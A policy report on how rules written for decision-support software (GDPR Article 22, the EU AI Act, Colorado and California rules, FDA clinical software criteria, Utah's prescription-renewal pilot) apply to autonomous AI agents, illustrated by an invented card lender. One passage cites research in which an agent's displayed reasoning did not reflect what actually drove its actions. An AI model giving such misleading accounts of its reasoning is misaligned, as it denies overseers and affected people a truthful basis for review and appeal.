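# Governance frameworks built for decision support, and their gaps for autonomous AI agents

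## Decision support, autonomous agents and where controls attach

Many of the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in lending, medicine, employment and public administration were developed around decision support, which is software that gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a credit score shown to an underwriter and a ranked list of job applicants. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems itself, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing records. When a deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) replaces decision support with an agent, the old rules still apply, but some of them include a step that only a human decision-maker could perform.

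In *The Agentic Governance Gap* (INFORMS, 2026), Dave Chatterjee calls the older decision-support arrangement a copilot model, in which "a system proposes, a person disposes". He writes that approval workflows, review gates and audit trails all assume a person stands between the recommendation and its consequence, and that companies adopt agents precisely to remove that person. BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook* makes the same criticism of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both are short opinion pieces, and they overstate the case a little. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), Singapore's earlier Model AI Governance Framework described AI output as a prediction, recommendation or classification, but it also had a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for systems that carry out decisions with no human oversight. Regulators had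 therefore considered software that acts alone, and the problem lies in the individual controls.

### The chain that older frameworks assume

Written out, the assumed sequence has seven links:

data → model output → human judgement → decision → action → notice → appeal

The running example is an invented card lender. Each night, the lender's model computes scores from account histories and credit-bureau data. An underwriter, the employee who judges credit risk, reads a customer's score alongside their file, forms a judgment and records a decision, such as lowering the customer's credit limit. The account system then carries out the decision. The lender informs the customer by letter, and the customer can object and have someone review the decision.

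Each control applies to a particular step in the process. Validators test the model's output, and rules on human review cover the judgement. The decision or the action triggers the duty to give notice, and an appeal sends the case to a person who can change the result. Human judgement and the decision are particularly important because they separate the output from its effect and leave a record that notices and appeals can refer to.

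Now the lender hands the work to an agent, which takes 20,000 account actions a day, or about one every four seconds. It cuts limits, freezes accounts, offers payment plans and answers would-be applicants. This is ahead of common banking practice. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes banks as using traditional AI in credit risk but remaining cautious about AI in core front-office decisions.

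### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop, based on what happens if that person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a "gate", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. The person is on the loop, and works as a "switch", if the process finishes without them but they could have stopped or changed it. An approval button and a veto button can look almost identical on a screen, but they have different effects when nobody responds. If the system proposes cutting a customer's limit while the underwriter is at lunch, the limit stays where it was under the approval design and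 is cut under the veto design.

The test concerns only causal position. On this account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate no matter how routine the signing has become. Baum and Laux treat the person's capacity, information and authority as separate requirements.

Their "on the loop" category covers people who watch in real time, people who review logs periodically and people who set limits before the system starts. An output can be changed only by someone who can intervene before it takes effect, so people who review logs afterward can change only what the system does next. At the card lender, a cut to a customer's credit limit takes effect within seconds, so the staff who watch the agent's dashboard are in practice reviewing cuts that have already happened.

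One person can also have different roles for different actions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The lender could likewise require an underwriter's approval for account closures but let the agent cut limits unless the underwriter overrides it. A claim that "the agent has a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies the action.

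Writers also disagree on terms, so a vendor who promises a "human in the loop" could mean either decision support or a system in which AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for the second and calls the first "AI-in-the-loop".

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale of five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separable from capability. To illustrate this, they describe how an agent with the same model, tools and environment would handle one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United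 States, at each level. The last column below applies their scheme to the card lender.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Controls the user must have | At the card lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Control of planning; invocation or approval before actions | An underwriter asks for a summary of a file, then decides |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | The underwriter and the agent split the day's files, and the underwriter can take any file back |
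| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks how to treat seasonal workers, then revises its planned cuts |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | The agent cuts limits alone but asks before halving one |
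| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs | An emergency off-switch | The agent makes every cut; staff watch and can shut it down |

The lender's agent, as described so far, is at level 5. Moving it to level 4 would require approval triggers, which are conditions set in advance at which an agent must stop and ask a person. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), an October Reuters article carried by the Express Tribune, reports that the Financial Stability Board has called for such triggers, graded by risk. Feng and colleagues leave two problems open at level 4. Users may stop paying attention to what they approve, and an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

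Agents near the top of the scale are ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and applied the same five levels. Chat assistants mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. The products closest to the lender's are enterprise platforms, on which a business configures its own agents. People stay closely involved while designing these agents, but once deployed the agents often run at levels 3 to 5. On six of the platforms, an event such as a new email or a database change can start the agent, which then works with nobody involved. The index relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, included no tests of its own, and stopped at the end of 2025. It also covered only products that already had a fair degree of autonomy, so it cannot show how much of the wider AI market has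 moved toward greater autonomy.

The five-level scale is limited as a governance tool because it covers only the user's controls. The "user" is whoever issues the request, and may be another AI system. At the card lender, the user is the lender, which could have every control in the table while the cardholder, who does not appear in it, had none. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists notice, a way to contest the outcome, and an accountable institution as needs of affected people who are not the ones delegating. Those needs correspond to the later links of the chain, where an autonomy level gives no guidance.

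### Four ways to depend on a human decider

A control can depend on a human decision-maker in four ways. It may need a decision that triggers it, a pause between output and effect, a single output to examine, or a person to answer for the result. One control may have several of these dependencies. These categories are this report's own and have no legal standing.

A decision event is an identifiable moment that settles an outcome for a person and can trigger a legal duty. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that both loop models grew up around systems with identifiable points for intervention, whereas an agent can take a series of low-stakes actions whose combined effect is severe. Suppose the lender's agent withholds a payment plan on Monday and then cuts the same customer's limit by $300 on each of four Fridays. A rule that begins "when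 the lender decides" could refer to any of these five actions, and perhaps nobody would have flagged any of them as important.

Prior review requires an action to wait while the reviewer considers it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that if an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, the exchange is notification rather than control. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, lists time among the things that governance frameworks take for granted. Spending three minutes on each of 20,000 daily actions would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts, and a lender that employed them would lose much of its reason for buying the agent. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that continuous review of single actions defeats the autonomy that motivated the deployment.

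Other controls depend on having a single output to examine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes oversight of conventional systems as focused on a single prediction or risk score and whether it was correct. A validator can compare last year's scores with last year's defaults, and US bank guidance has long tied model risk to decisions based on a model's output. An agent instead produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of its steps, tool calls and intermediate choices on one task. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it. It is also harder to tell whether an agent's work is correct, because the agent may look up the wrong account even when the risk score is sound.

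*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) starts from the EU AI Act, which gives duties to providers and deployers on the assumption that they can bear meaningful responsibility. Its formal model supports that assumption for most systems the Act covers. The assumption may fail where several highly autonomous agents and human deciders form feedback loops, each shaping what the others do next. A single agent that adjusts card limits outside such a loop would not meet that condition. The Financial Stability Board's draft likewise leaves ultimate accountability with institutions and individuals, even where machines do most of the monitoring. The lender therefore still answers for the cut to a customer's limit, but it no longer has an employee who looked at the account and can explain the decision.

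### One limit cut, twice

A cardholder has a limit of $8,000 and owes $5,900. The cardholder is late paying a car loan at another company, and the lender's score for the account drops from 702 to 641.

In the older design, an underwriter receives the file the next morning. The underwriter sees the score and a note that the customer called last week about a new job with a later payday, which might explain the late payment. The underwriter considers this but still lowers the limit to $6,000 and types two reasons. The letter goes out that afternoon.

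In the newer design, the credit bureau's update starts the agent at 2:10 a.m. The agent retrieves a year of transactions, calls the scoring model, finds the note about the job and messages the customer to offer a payment plan. After six hours without a reply, it lowers the limit to $6,000. At 8:40 a.m., the customer's card is declined for a $240 repair at a garage. The lender can quickly restore the limit, but that will not undo the disruption to the customer's morning.

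| Link | With the underwriter | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A standard file | Changed: the agent selects which records to retrieve |
| Model output | One score | Changed: the score is one intermediate result among several |
| Human judgement | The underwriter weighs the score against the note | Gone |
| Decision | A dated entry with two reasons | Gone as a separate event; it merges with the instruction to the account system |
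| Action | The limit falls after the entry | Kept, and almost immediate |
| Notice | Follows from the entry | Weakened: the lender must tie it to some other event and find the reasons elsewhere |
| Appeal | A colleague can ask the underwriter | Weakened: the reviewer has a log, and nobody to ask |

The log may well hold more detail than two typed reasons, but it may also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which the reasoning an agent displayed did not reflect what drove its actions.

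However, this comparison assumes an underwriter who exercises real judgement. Suppose instead that the underwriter cleared 300 files a day, at about a minute and a half each, and followed the score nearly every time. Human deciders were often nominal in this way long before agents arrived, and Mitchell and colleagues say plainly that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. Such a lender already had a gap at "human judgement", which the agent only makes visible. The other losses are new, because even an inattentive underwriter produced a dated decision, delayed the cut until morning, worked from one score that a validator could test, and was a named person who could be reached by telephone.

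## When the law treats an outcome as a decision

The cardholder whose limit fell to $6,000 overnight may have a right to notice, an explanation or a review, but only if the cut meets a statutory definition. These definitions usually depend on whether there was a decision and how large a part a machine played in it, and legislators have set the required part at very different levels. When the lender replaces its underwriter with an agent, it therefore comes under some rules for the first time and may lose exemptions from others. Under a few rules, the cut may no longer count as a decision.

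### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the provision applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". The court also held that, despite the word "right", the provision is in principle a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

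The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which says a decision may include a "measure". The recital's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Cutting a credit limit and freezing an account also look like measures, whatever the lender calls them internally.

A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. Article 22 therefore doesn't apply to the lender when an underwriter really weighs the score against the file, but it does when the agent makes the cut itself. Staff who watch the agent's dashboard probably don't change this, since they see each cut only afterwards. The recital treats automatic refusals of online credit applications as automated even though people write the rules behind them, which weakens any argument that the lender's managers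 made the decision when they set the agent's rules months earlier.

Whether the cut meets the condition about effects depends on the customer's circumstances. This cardholder has a fairly strong case because the cut left $100 of available credit, too little for the garage bill. The case would be much weaker if the card were unused, and the GDPR sets no numerical threshold to separate the two.

Even when all three conditions hold, Article 22(2) allows the decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Removing the underwriter therefore does not automatically make the cut unlawful, but the lender needs one of these exceptions and must provide the safeguards that come with it, such as human intervention under Article 22(3).

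The contract exception is the most obvious one for the lender to use, but it requires the automated decision to be "necessary". European data protection authorities interpreted that word narrowly in guidelines finalised in 2018, so a company cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work. This is a problem for the lender, which managed card accounts with an underwriter until it bought the agent. However, the guidelines also accept that volume can make automation necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. The lender could cite its 20,000 account actions a day, although many of them happen only because an agent can take them cheaply.

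With narrow exceptions, Article 22(4) also bars solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religious belief. This limit matters more for agents than for scoring models. An underwriter with a standard file would rarely see such data, but the agent retrieves a year of transactions, which may include pharmacy bills and donations to a church. The lender would need to show that these did not influence the cut.

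### When the score is already the decision

Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if one computed a score, another refused the customer, and neither counted as making an automated decision. The SCHUFA case tested this arrangement. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

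The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that treating the score as preparatory would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 of the GDPR would then not apply to SCHUFA, the credit agency. OQ, the loan applicant, could not obtain an explanation from the bank either, since a bank generally does not know how the agency reached its score.

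Earlier steps can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends within one company. The court was worried about a gap that arose because three parties were involved, whereas the card lender computes its own score and could explain it. If the lender relied heavily on a score bought from a credit bureau, the bureau might also be making Article 22 decisions.

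The ruling also helps in analyzing an agent's trajectory, because it shows that an intermediate result can count as the decision if it almost determines the outcome. If a fall in the lender's score nearly always leads to a lower limit, a court could treat the score as the decision, even if the agent read other information before acting.

### When a person only signs

The opposite problem arises when a company says that people made a decision but those people did very little. Uber drivers took this problem to court after the company closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged the suspected fraud, and two members of a risk team then had to agree on the closure. In 2021, an Amsterdam judge accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*.

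On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber described internal protocols that required staff to look beyond the software's output, but it did not explain how staff had influenced these outcomes. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found real human intervention plausible in that case. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, reports that Uber had not shown that its team in Krakow performed much more than a "purely symbolic act".

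The appeal depended largely on proof. Two named employees and a written protocol were not enough without some evidence of what the employees had done. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on the Amsterdam rulings, cites the 2018 guidelines, which require a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender whose underwriter almost always followed the score may therefore have been making solely automated decisions for years before it bought an agent.

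A later case concerned decisions made with no human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that software suspended drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or removed them for low ratings. The Dutch authority found that even the temporary suspensions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn through the platform while suspended. By similar reasoning, an overnight freeze on a credit card might also count as a significant effect, though it is usually less serious than losing an income.

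Uber disputes much of this. The company says its suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber is appealing, so the fine may be reduced or overturned.

### Revisions to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, describes the new version as a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The new version would also state that a company may decide by automated means alone even if a human could make the decision instead. For the card lender, that would remove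 the main objection to the contract exception, that an underwriter could do the work. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The change had not become law by early December 2026. In February, national governments began work on a compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). EDRi was commenting on the February draft, so its assessment is not evidence of what the October position contains. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the next stage is trilogue,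 the three-way talks among the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission. Until those talks produce a new law, a lender with EU customers must comply with the existing Article 22.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

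The agent's limit cut would still meet the UK definition, but the rules that follow are less strict. For most significant automated decisions, the lender no longer needs to show contractual necessity, explicit consent or legal authorisation. It must tell the customer about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Restrictions like the old ones still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, so a lender could become subject to them just by letting its agent use the pharmacy bills and church donations in the transaction history.

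### The AI Act's exemption for assisting tasks

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decision-making. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
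- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under each description, someone else carries out the substance of the assessment. Using software to sort applicants' documents into folders for the lender's underwriter could be a preparatory task. If the lender then lets an agent sort the documents, judge the application and send the refusal, the exemption should no longer apply, because the agent is now carrying out the assessment. The US exemption for some clinical software is similarly weak because it relies on a clinician who can independently review a recommendation.

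The card lender's scoring model, however, never qualified for the exemption. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and estimating from someone's account history whether they will repay is profiling. The model is therefore high-risk whether an underwriter reads its scores or an agent calls it. The exemption matters mainly for the tools around the score, such as document sorting. The credit category also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so the same agent could be covered when it cuts limits for credit risk but not when it freezes accounts for suspected fraud.

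The exemption depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and documentation. But a vendor may sell a general business agent as an assistant, and a bank may then connect it to the account system and let it act. The Act partly addresses this by making a deployer take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Someone still has to notice that the purpose has changed, which is harder when the only visible change is one more permission in a settings menu.

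The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to the lender. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the Act moved separately from the GDPR proposals and is already law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official EU statement, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) places credit scoring in the stand-alone group. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which the lender must follow now.

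### How much of the judgement a tool must replace

Whether US state and city rules cover a technology depends on how they word its role in a decision. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Colorado's new statute covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion. The table applies each test to the lender, except that it uses a hiring example for New York because the city's law does not cover credit.

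| Rule | What brings a tool within it | With a person who weighs the score | With an agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts only if they can interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Outside | Inside, subject to the exemption for financial data |
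| Colorado SB 26-189 | The tool materially influences a consequential decision | Inside if the score plays a meaningful role | Inside |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A score or other "simplified output" is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions | Inside only if a recruiter gives the score that much weight | Probably inside if the agent relies on such an output; otherwise unclear |

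California's test is close to Article 22. The lender's system meets the definition if the underwriter is removed and no other competent reviewer takes their place. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The cardholder may gain little, though, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a card lender holds about its customers. California also has separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, that extend to systems that only "facilitate" a human decision. A system that makes recommendations to a manager can therefore be covered when the decision is about a job but not when it is about a loan.

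Colorado's test depends much less on whether the underwriter is present. The National Law Review (2026) explains "material influence" as playing a meaningful role in the decision. The lender's score plausibly did that already, so handing the work to an agent changes little. It would be odd for the law to cover software that influences a decision but exempt software that makes one, though a lawyer could argue that a tool cannot "influence" a decision it makes by itself.

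The Colorado law is new and still somewhat unsettled. The state's 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, was repealed before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

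Colorado's rewritten AI law covers lending, among other areas, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) reports. But Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the rewrite removed the requirements for risk assessment programmes and impact assessments, along with the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Consumer notices, disclosures after an adverse outcome and some limited consumer rights remain. A broad definition can therefore come with fairly light duties, whereas Article 22 combines a narrow definition with heavier ones.

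The wording of New York City's law fits decision support best because it is written for tools that issue a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, that an employer then uses. Suppose the lender hires underwriters through an agent that reads applications, exchanges messages with candidates and stops replying to some of them. If the agent ranks everyone and contacts the top ten, the law probably applies. If it never produces a ranking, the employer could argue that there was no simplified output to use, even though the agent had replaced the recruiter entirely. US credit law avoids this problem because its definition of adverse action does not depend on how much of the work a machine did.

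### Outcomes that build up in small steps

These definitions are also easiest to apply when someone can identify an outcome and when it happened. The customer whose credit was cut by $300 on each of four Fridays, and who wasn't offered a payment plan, loses $1,200 of credit and perhaps a chance to catch up on the debt. Yet the lender could argue that each cut was too small to be "similarly significant", and that not offering a plan wasn't a decision.

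SCHUFA only partly resolves the customer's case. The court read "decision" broadly and rejected an interpretation that would make Article 22 easy to circumvent, so a lender that deliberately split one large cut into four would probably not avoid the article. But the case involved a single score with a determining role, and the court did not say whether several small acts can add up to one decision. An agent might also make four cuts because it reassesses the account every week, without anyone trying to avoid Article 22.

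Ride-hailing platforms raise the same problem. On the day of its account-closure ruling, the Amsterdam appeal court also ruled on drivers' requests for information about how software matched them with passengers and set prices. Metikoš reports that the court read the right to that information as limited to Article 22 decisions but still largely granted the requests. This suggests that a series of individually modest choices can qualify as such a decision. In a Dutch class claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its system sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver receives it, because those choices determine the work and income available to drivers.

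A win for the drivers would help the cardholder with the four Friday cuts, each of which has a date and an amount, as a fare does. It would help less with the payment plan, because the agent may never have considered offering one, in which case the log contains no refusal. The cardholder also may not know that other people received an offer.

### A letter that was not a decision

In an Australian case, a court found that the tax office had made no decision, even though its official letter had announced an outcome. In late 2014 a taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and did not read the letter before it went out. The letter described the sum as including estimated interest.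 Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time, but in 2016 the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled 2–1 against Pintarich. The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but held that a decision to cancel interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had agreed to a payment date but had not decided whether to cancel the interest, so the letter did not count as a decision to cancel it.

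Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought this understanding of a decision was becoming an "artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and in his view the legal idea of a decision had to allow for outcomes reached without human thought. He would have looked at the circumstances and how the act appeared to the world. On that approach, the letter counted as a decision because an authorised officer had sent it in the ordinary course of his work. He also warned that officials should not be able to disown a letter by saying they had meant something else.

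The case does not establish that automated decisions have no legal force in Australia. A person was handling Pintarich's request, and the dispute arose because the template did not match what that person intended. The majority called the facts quite unusual and accepted that its general test might not suit every issue. Parliament can also avoid the problem by statute, and Justice Kerr cited a business names law under which a computer program's decision is treated as the agency's own. Still, it is hard to see how an AI agent working without any officer could supply the mental process that the majority required. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision". The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

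When a public agency uses an AI agent, the consequences could favour either the agency or the citizen. A citizen whom the agent promised a refund might find that the promise does not bind the agency. A citizen whose benefit the agent stopped might argue that nobody had validly exercised the power to stop it, or might instead struggle to identify a decision that a court could review.

The card lender exercises no statutory power of this kind, so *Pintarich* would not apply to its accounts. If its agent mistakenly offered a customer a generous payment plan, the dispute would probably be about contract law, specifically what the message offered and whether the customer accepted. Pintarich also tried to argue contract, but only after his appeal had begun. The court refused to consider the argument because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised it at trial.

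## Clinical software and the clinician's independent review

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves courts to work out how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated. In the US, Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, is more specific. It takes software out of the legal definition of a medical device when the software is made for a health professional who receives a recommendation, can check the reasons for it, and then decides. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the maker then avoids the device requirements that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies before and after sale.

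### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to qualify. The FDA explains how it interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026.

| Criterion | What the software must do | What this takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors | A clinician can check known facts more easily than a machine's reading of a scan |
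| 2. Content | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines | The clinician has the training to understand it |
| 3. Recipient | Support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A qualified person decides what happens next |
| 4. Review | Let that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | The reasons are on display, and the professional has time to weigh them |

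To satisfy the review criterion, the FDA expects makers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its output. Clinicians should also be told if any of the patient's data is missing. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. A program that suggests blood-pressure drugs and shows the relevant guideline could meet the criterion, but an alarm that warns of sepsis within the hour could not, because the doctor must act before checking its reasoning. Software for patients is also generally a device, according to CITI Program, a provider of research training.

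Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the January revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. However, one change brings the exemption closer to automation. The 2022 guidance expected software to offer a clinician options, so a program that named one specific treatment generally failed the third criterion. *Understanding the FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (Maregowda, 2026) reports that the FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The clinician's only choice may then be to accept or refuse the recommendation, which makes it more important that they read the reasons for it. The revision does not discuss agents, and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026)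 notes that it does not specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without public comment.

### When the software writes the prescription

Suppose software renews a blood-pressure prescription and sends it straight to a pharmacy. No health professional receives a recommendation, so the software fails the third criterion. Nobody reviews the basis for the renewal before the patient gets the drug, so it fails the fourth too. Better explanations would not help, because a doctor who reads them a week later is reviewing treatment that has already begun. The maker could argue that the pharmacist is the reviewing professional, but a pharmacist normally receives an order without the reasoning behind it.

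Software outside the exemption is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's requirements for a device depend on its risk. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, a process known as 510(k) clearance. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through "De Novo" classification, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. After sale, makers must maintain a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

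After software is cleared, its maker can document a minor change internally, but must submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the maker has also been able to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, their risks and how the maker will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan might cover retraining a prescription-renewal system on newer data, but probably not letting it start patients on new drugs. Removing a physician who had approved every renewal would probably also require a new application.

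### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has begun testing software of this kind under state law. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to relax particular state rules for a limited period, if the agency that regulates the industry also signs. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, and the pilot started in January 2026.

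The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The office's May memo, *Policy Memorandum* (2026), describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring exclusion is not strict, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memo itself gives kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

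A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It must pass the case on if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a drug-related problem. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a doctor.

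The agreement reduces the physician's role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews renewals | What the review can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before each one reaches the pharmacy | Whether this patient gets the drug |
| Two | Next 1,000 | After the AI issues them, in every case | The patient's later treatment, and the system |
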